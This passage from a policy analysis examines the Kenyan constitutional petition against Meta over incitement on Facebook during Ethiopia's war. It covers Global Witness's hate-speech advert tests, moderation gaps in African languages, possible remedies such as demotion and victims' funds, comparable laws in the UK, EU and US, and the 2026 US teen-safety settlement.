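In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness, working with Foxglove, tested Facebook's moderation of adverts before Kenya's August election. It wrote 10 adverts in English and 10 in Swahili, using real examples of hate speech that called for rape, slaughter and beheading. According to Nation's *How undercover probe caught Facebook napping on Kenya elections*, the group set up an innocuous account with a linked page that posed as a news outlet, then submitted the adverts for approval in the ordinary way.

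Facebook approved the Swahili adverts easily. WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech* reports that Facebook rejected some of the English ones at first, apparently for profanity and bad grammar. Facebook eventually approved all 20, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Facebook's moderation failed this test in English too, so the test is not clear evidence that Facebook protects African languages less well, though campaigners often use it that way. Global Witness said the result raised serious questions about moderation in English. The initial rejections do hint at a difference, because Facebook's system checked the English adverts closely enough to reject them for swearing, though it missed the calls for murder. A proper comparison would need the same adverts aimed at American users.

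The sample is also small. Even if the adverts had been selected at random, a system that stops a quarter of such adverts could have approved all ten. But Facebook reviews adverts before they run and takes money for them, so it had a better chance to stop these than it has with ordinary posts.

Meta replied that it had taken "extensive steps" to catch hate speech in Kenya and had "dedicated teams of Swahili speakers and proactive detection technology", quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report says Facebook has failed to control hate speech*. Global Witness then submitted two more adverts, and Facebook approved those as well. In an earlier test in Ethiopia, a Meta spokesperson conceded that Facebook should not have approved the Amharic adverts, and Facebook then approved two more. Meta's assurances therefore failed the only check that Global Witness could make, though that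 check covered only four adverts.

### What software can do with African languages

Chamisa cites a 2025 survey, *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, which found that 42 African languages had meaningful coverage in the models it compared, and that only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy had consistent coverage. He concludes that more than 98% of Africa's languages are invisible to moderation systems. That doesn't follow, because the survey covered general-purpose language models, not the software that Meta or TikTok uses to moderate. A platform can train its own classifier for a language that chatbots handle badly, or neglect a language that they handle well.

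The survey does support the more modest point that most African languages have little digital text, so anyone who builds moderation software for them has little to train it on. But Amharic and Swahili, the languages in the Global Witness tests, are among the four with the best coverage. A lack of suitable technology would therefore be a poor explanation for failures in those two languages now, though it might have been a better one in 2021.

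A platform can officially cover a language and still leave large gaps in how it moderates it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in Washington studied Kenya and Tanzania in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024). Sheng, the slang of young Kenyans, is hard for software to learn because it changes fast and has many variants, according to Mwanaspoti's *Why Kiswahili content moderation is nightmare for social media giants*. KICTANet's *Content Moderation of Kiswahili on Social Media Platforms* summarises the CDT study's comparison of three companies. Meta applied uniform global policies. TikTok tried to allow for local culture but relied mainly on Kenyan moderators, who could miss what a phrase meant in Tanzania. The Tanzanian forum JamiiForums understood context better because it used native moderators from each country.

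Researchers are working on the shortage of data. The 2025 AfricaNLP workshop included work on detecting hate speech in Hausa and Igbo, and the Canadian company Cohere has added African-language data to its Aya model. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap for the larger languages, but users benefit only once platforms adopt them. Meta says its hate speech tools work in more than 100 languages. Okong'o replies that internal evidence shows their accuracy varies widely, and that Meta publishes figures on what it removes but not on the user reports it ignores.

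### A regulator's view

In November 2025 Mutemi's side gained some official support from the Competition Commission of South Africa. Its *Final Report and Decision of the Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry* (2025), in a paragraph reproduced in Foxglove's *Meta “drag their feet” on incitement in Africa, says South African regulator* (2025), called it "likely" that platforms take incitement more seriously in America and Europe and "drag their feet" in Africa and other developing countries. The Commission's example was that Meta "allegedly" changed its algorithms within hours of the Capitol riot in January 2021. It also described the difference as a decision about resources, with fewer languages covered and fewer trusted partners in developing countries.

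Foxglove presents this as a finding that Meta is "totally indifferent to safety in African countries". The Commission's wording is much more cautious, with "likely" and "allegedly" in the key sentences, and the quoted paragraph gives no response time for any African case to compare with the few hours after the Capitol riot. The paragraph is also not independent of the Ethiopia petition, since Foxglove had submitted evidence from Abrham Meareg. The inquiry was mainly about how platforms affect the news business, but the Commission took moderation seriously enough to propose an industry code and a social media ombud, as *CompCom wants govt to set up social media ombud* (Malinga, 2025) reports. Its paragraph is best read as the considered opinion of a regulator that heard one side's evidence on Ethiopia, and perhaps Meta's too, but did not measure anything.

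### Discrimination without proof of a death

Article 27 of Kenya's constitution forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, ethnic or social origin, and language. Just Security explains that this ban binds companies as well as the state, because the bill of rights applies to all "persons", which the constitution defines to include corporations.

The petitioners argue, roughly, that Meta offers the same product in Nairobi, Addis Ababa and New York but gives some users much more protection than others, depending on their origin and language. They say Meta knows that the product needs safety systems, and Haugen told American senators that the company had publicly admitted that engagement-based ranking was dangerous without them. On this view, the unequal protection is itself the violation, even before it leads to any harm.

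For some remedies, this avoids the hardest problem in the petition, which is showing that Facebook's conduct led to a particular killing. A court could declare that Meta had discriminated and order it to improve its moderation without such proof. But to compensate the Meareg family, it would presumably still want some link between the unequal treatment and the murder.

The petitioners also have to say what equal treatment would be. Equal spending per user is a poor standard, because a system for Tigrinya serves far fewer people than one for English and would need more money per user to keep them equally safe. Equal error rates would be fairer, but no company could achieve them across 2,000 languages. Another possible standard is protection in proportion to risk. Facebook has already accepted something like this. Platformer's *The tier list* describes how the company began developing an approach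 to "at-risk countries" in 2019. Amharic in 2021 is an easy case by that standard, because it had tens of millions of speakers, Ethiopia was at war, and Facebook knew both facts.

Language looks like a firmer ground for a discrimination claim than race or region. Okong'o cites a Harvard study in which 49% of English posts were flagged against 21% of Spanish ones, so speakers of other languages may get less protection in rich countries too. Meta could use this to deny that it singles out Africans. But Article 27 lists language separately, and it covers indirect discrimination, where a policy that looks neutral burdens one group more than another. Justice Mugambi's question for the larger bench is whether Meta's systems deliberately discriminate between regions, which is harder to prove. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the leaked documents show that Facebook was well aware that its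 weaker moderation outside English left it open to abuse. That awareness wouldn't prove that the company intended the disparity, but it would make it hard for Meta to plead ignorance.

Meta's answer on Ethiopia, quoted by Just Security, is that it had spent more than two years building its capacity to catch hateful content "in the languages that are spoken most widely in the country". Prioritizing those languages is sensible, and scarce training data is a real obstacle. But the answer describes effort rather than results, and it explains why software misses posts better than why people fail to act on them. In the case of Meareg Amare, Meta's local partners had raised the posts with the company in two meetings. By then, removing them depended on someone deciding to do it, not on having software or a moderator that could understand the language.

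Nobody outside Meta can make the comparison needed to show whether that delay was discrimination. The petitioners would have to compare it with how quickly the company acts when trusted partners warn it that a page has published an American professor's photograph and neighbourhood and accused him of helping in massacres.

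## What would redesign and a duty of care require of platforms?

The petitioners want the High Court to order changes to how Facebook works and compensation for victims. Katiba Institute lists five demands: a formal apology for Meareg Amare's murder, a victims' fund, an end to the promotion of viral hate, the demotion of incitement such as death threats and doxxing (publishing someone's address or identity to expose them), and enough moderators for eastern and southern Africa. In her CIVICUS interview, Mutemi also asks for an accessible way to escalate dangerous posts and for systems trained on diverse local data.

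The fund is the only demand with a specific figure. If a court granted the others, it would have to decide what counts as compliance. The table gives one plausible reading of each.

| Demand | What would change on Facebook | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop promoting viral hate | Posts gain no points for predicted comments and reshares, at least in places at risk | Ranking settings; reach compared with a newest-first feed |
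| Demote incitement and doxxing | Software cuts the score of posts that probably threaten or expose someone | Test posts in each language; reach before and after demotion |
| Hire enough moderators | People who read the language decide on reports sooner | Staff numbers by language; decision times; blind rechecks of old decisions |
| Open an urgent route for complaints | Someone in danger reaches a human reviewer without joining the ordinary queue | Time from complaint to answer, and to removal |
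| Train systems on local data | Software recognises threats in Amharic or Tigrinya, including slang | Error rates on posts that independent speakers have labelled |
| Pay into a victims' fund | Nothing | Payments and recipients |

### The size of the fund

Katiba Institute puts the provisional claim at 250 billion Kenyan shillings ($2 billion) for harm from ordinary posts and 50 billion (about $400 million) for harm from sponsored ones. The total is $2.4 billion, the same figure CIVICUS gives. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *£2bn Meta court case over Ethiopian hate speech clears legal hurdle* (2025) reports two funds totalling £1.8 billion, about the same amount. But when the petitioners filed the case, Amnesty International reported a fund of 200 billion shillings, or $1.6 billion.

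Both dollar figures assume about 125 shillings to the dollar, so exchange rates don't explain the gap. More likely, Amnesty left out the sponsored posts. Adding 50 billion shillings for them gives 250 billion, the sum in The Standard's *Facebook's Ethiopia Sh250b hate speech case puts Big Tech under test*. Either the petitioners later raised the main claim, or Katiba Institute counted the sponsored posts twice. In a separate labour case, 185 former moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*.

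Meta could afford any of these sums, the largest of which is about two weeks of its 2024 profit. Deciding who should receive the money would be harder. Meta has paid into a fund before. Barrett (2025), in *How Lawsuits In Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable*, describes an $85 million settlement with more than 10,000 American content reviewers, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. Employment records show who worked as a reviewer, but no such list exists for victims of incitement. A court could limit payments to people who were attacked after a post named them. That limit would include the Meareg family but exclude a Tigrayan family attacked after months of general incitement.

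### Promoting less and demoting more

Facebook could stop promoting viral hate without identifying any hateful posts. In the invented example of 2018 ranking, a post accusing a man of treason scored 0.67 and a wedding photo 0.31. If Facebook gave no points for predicted comments and reshares, the accusation would drop to 0.17 and the photo to 0.25. The software would not have to understand either post, so the change would work as well in Tigrinya as in English. However, an appeal for a missing child would also lose points.

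Demotion multiplies a post's score by some fraction if software judges that the post probably breaks a rule. Halving the accusation's score would leave it at about 0.34, still above the wedding photo, so an order to "demote" would achieve little unless it also specified by how much. The software also has to recognise the threat, which is difficult in African languages because the tools for them are weak.

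Demotion can easily affect the wrong posts. Fisseha Tekle reported on violence by all sides in the war, and an honest account of a massacre uses many of the same words as a post calling for one, as does a survivor's furious post about the killers. Users usually notice when a post disappears, but they may never learn that Facebook has shown it to fewer people. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users when they demote a post and why, and a Kenyan court could order the same.

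Demotion alone is too weak for doxxing, because one reader with the address may be enough to carry out an attack. A better rule would keep such a post out of feeds at once and have a person decide within hours whether to remove it. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions", a term that normally covers demotion, to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its MSI figures. If she is right, an order that required only demotion would give Meta the option it already preferred.

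### What Facebook did after 6 January 2021

Katiba Institute says demotion should start, at the least, with the emergency steps Facebook took after the attack on the US Capitol. These were break-glass measures, meaning emergency changes to ranking and moderation that slow the spread of dangerous posts in a crisis. Facebook had prepared dozens of them for the November 2020 election and relaxed many once it was over. On the day of the attack it announced these changes:

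- More group administrators had to approve posts before they appeared.
- Software switched off comments on posts in groups where hate speech or incitement began to run high.
- AI systems demoted posts that were likely to break the rules.

Facebook also removed praise for the attack and suspended Donald Trump's account. It had stopped recommending political groups before the election and later made that change permanent.

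The company could act the same day because it had already built and used such tools. The important demand for Ethiopia is therefore preparation. An order to act quickly in the next crisis would achieve little if nobody had tested the measures in the languages people were using.

Facebook has not published a measurement of what the January changes achieved. The nearest evidence is in a 2024 letter to *Science*, in which Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues examined the emergency changes made from November 2020 to March 2021 and found that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about a quarter. That is a large effect for temporary changes, but it concerns untrustworthy news rather than incitement, and it doesn't show which measures worked.

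The cost is even less clear, because Facebook released no figures for lost engagement or advertising. In 2021 Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of safety, compared the measures to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. The comparison fairly describes the burden on ordinary users, but it also suits Facebook, which would rather not use such measures.

These measures might not have saved Meareg Amare. The changes to administrator approval and comments applied to groups, whereas the accusations against him came from a page. Those changes could have slowed copies shared into groups, but only demotion would have affected the original posts, and only if Facebook's software had detected the threat in them. A limit on repeated resharing would not have required understanding the posts' language.

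According to Amnesty International, the petitioners claim that Meta made none of its crisis adjustments in Ethiopia. That is probably too strong, since leaked documents and Meta's safety update both mention some. The petitioners would have a stronger case if they argued that the measures came late or were too weak. The court could test that by ordering Meta to disclose when it switched on each measure and at what strength.

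### A duty of care by another route

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. A company that takes reasonable precautions meets the duty even if it fails to prevent a death. In the CIVICUS interview where she sets out her demands, Mutemi talks about human rights and does not use the phrase "duty of care".

The petition's constitutional claims could produce a similar result. Article 23 of Kenya's constitution lets the High Court grant declarations, injunctions and compensation for violations of the Bill of Rights. The petitioners can therefore seek money for past harm and an order about future conduct in one case. They don't first have to persuade a judge that Facebook owed a duty of care in negligence to a man in Ethiopia whom its users had accused.

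But the constitution does not spell out what a careful platform does. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, help to define this. Under them, a company should look for ways its business could harm people, act on what it finds, track whether the action worked, and report the results. If it caused or contributed to harm, it should help to remedy that harm. The principles are not binding law, but Meta committed itself to them in its 2021 human rights policy, so a judge could reasonably use them to assess Meta's conduct.

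Foreseeability may be the easiest part for the petitioners to prove. Gathimba recalls that nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, urged social media companies to keep in regular contact with local groups in Ethiopia and to set up rapid channels for reporting dangerous posts. Meta had a channel for trusted partners, but one partner said that Facebook staff had answered a complaint by saying they were not "arbiters of truth". That would be a reasonable answer to a dispute about who started a battle, but a poor one to a complaint about the posts about Meareg.

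### British and European law

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties of care into statute. A platform must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, including how its algorithms affect how fast and how far that content spreads, and then take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. For adults, the main duties concern illegal content, because the government dropped a broader plan to cover legal but harmful posts. The Act clearly covers a death threat, but it might not cover a false claim that a professor helped rebels unless the claim amounted to an offence such as stirring up hatred.

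The Digital Services Act covers more kinds of harm. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and security. They have to examine their recommender algorithms and take account of regional and linguistic differences, which is close to what Mutemi wants for Africa. Independent auditors check their compliance, and approved researchers can ask for data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue.

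Neither the British nor the EU law protects people in Bahir Dar, because each was written for its own users. Both also let a company draft its own risk assessment, so a platform could produce a long document and change very little. Regulators can challenge the assessment, but this is slow. Tech Policy Press' *What Meta’s US Settlement on Child Safety Means for Europe* says the European Commission had reached preliminary findings that Meta broke the Digital Services Act over risks to children, but the matter was still open in August 2026.

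Kenya could still borrow much from Europe. Giving researchers access to platform data would help establish how far ranking spreads incitement, which the petitioners cannot prove from outside the company. An order to assess, test and report would remain useful for longer than an order to change a particular ranking weight. Facebook changed its 2018 weights within about two years, while the petition has been in court for almost four.

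### Governments and the power to censor

Ethiopia's government was a party to the war, so if it had enforced a duty to suppress incitement, it might have started by suppressing reports of its own army's crimes. CIPESA recounts that Ugandan authorities blocked Facebook days before the January 2021 election, after Meta removed accounts linked to pro-government influence operations. The block lasted more than five years, and access showed signs of returning only in June 2026.

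The danger of censorship is real, but it depends on who holds the power and what they can order. CIPESA advises governments to avoid blanket restrictions and to put enforcement under independent oversight, with due process and regular review. The petition fits this advice fairly well, since a judge who hears both sides and gives reasons is safer than a minister who decides which posts to remove. An order that changes how all posts are ranked is safer still, because officials can call a critic's post incitement but can't easily use a limit on reshares to silence one critic.

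Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side in the case because it wants outsourcing jobs. President William Ruto gave critics some reason to think so in December 2024, when he told the industry that a change in the law would spare it further lawsuits. That promise concerned workers' claims more than claims by victims of Facebook posts. But Barrett lists a public body, Kenya's commission on ethnic cohesion, among the petitioners' supporters.

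The petitioners' demand for more moderators could create jobs in Nairobi. But Justice Mugambi took jurisdiction because of the moderation done there, which gives Meta a reason to put the work in another country. A law that made platforms answerable wherever they have users would remove that incentive.

Enforcement is a separate problem. Nigeria fined Meta $220 million in 2024, partly for treating Nigerian consumers less favourably than users elsewhere, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta threatened to withdraw from the country, but CIPESA found that its services were still running when the payment deadline passed that June, and neither side had announced whether the company had paid. Kenya is a smaller market, and the fund would be about eleven times as large as the Nigerian fine. CIPESA recommends that African regulators work together, which would at least make it more expensive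 for a platform to carry out a threat to leave.

### What American law protects

American law helps to explain why Meta wants such disputes heard in California. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), a child of one of the nine people murdered at a Charleston church in 2015 argued that Facebook's algorithm had promoted material that radicalised the killer. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Meta. Shipton writes in *Courts push back on Meta’s legal strategy* that, under the ruling, a platform keeps its Section 230 immunity even when it ranks or recommends harmful content. Shipton is a lawyer at Global Witness, an interested party in the Ethiopia petition.

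American courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations. In 2024 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, held in Anderson v. TikTok that an algorithm's recommendations could count as the platform's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. Mutemi has cited the statute as one reason for the early failure of the Rohingya suit in the United States, but Shipton attributes the dismissal to a two-year time limit on injury claims.

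Section 230 does not bind a Kenyan judge. Shipton also notes that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights judged an algorithm by its results when it found that Meta's Irish company had discriminated by gender in how it showed job adverts. That complaint resembles the petitioners' argument about unequal treatment, though it did not concern violence.

### The $18 billion settlement

American states took a different approach, suing Meta over features they said hooked children and over misleading statements about safety. Meta settled on 26 August 2026, days into a trial. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), it will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that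 the court entered the main agreement as a judgment the same day.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta will hide like counts from them and mute notifications at night and during school hours. They can also choose a feed that is not personalised, which is the only change on the list that directly affects ranking. Adults don't get this option, and Facebook can keep ranking the posts they see by predicted engagement.

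Aisha Down (2026), in the Guardian's *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world*, concluded that the settlement would not meaningfully help Abrham Meareg or change what people see in war zones. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook employee and whistleblower, told her the settlement was like letting people smoke as much as they wanted for two hours a day. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes the same criticism. These criticisms are right, but the states had sued to protect children, not to stop incitement.

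The settlement is more useful to Mutemi as a precedent for enforcement. Meta accepted an independent auditor with wide access to its information and the right to take concerns to the states. That makes it harder to argue that no court could supervise changes to Facebook, although a Kenyan court would have less power to punish a breach. *Meta Owes the Rest of the World Its Teen Protections* (Dad, 2026) argues that the settlement ends a long dispute over whether protective defaults are feasible, and that Meta should now offer them worldwide. Dad sits on Meta's Oversight Board but wrote in a personal capacity. The argument applies only partly to Ethiopia, because software that detects incitement, unlike a time limit, does not work in every language.

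Meta also agreed to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, whereas Abrham Meareg waited four weeks for his first response. Meta could respond to a report without removing the content, so a Kenyan order would also need a deadline for decisions, and rechecks to make sure moderators were not rejecting complaints just to meet it. But a judge could enforce such a deadline using only Meta's records of complaints, without settling how the algorithm works.
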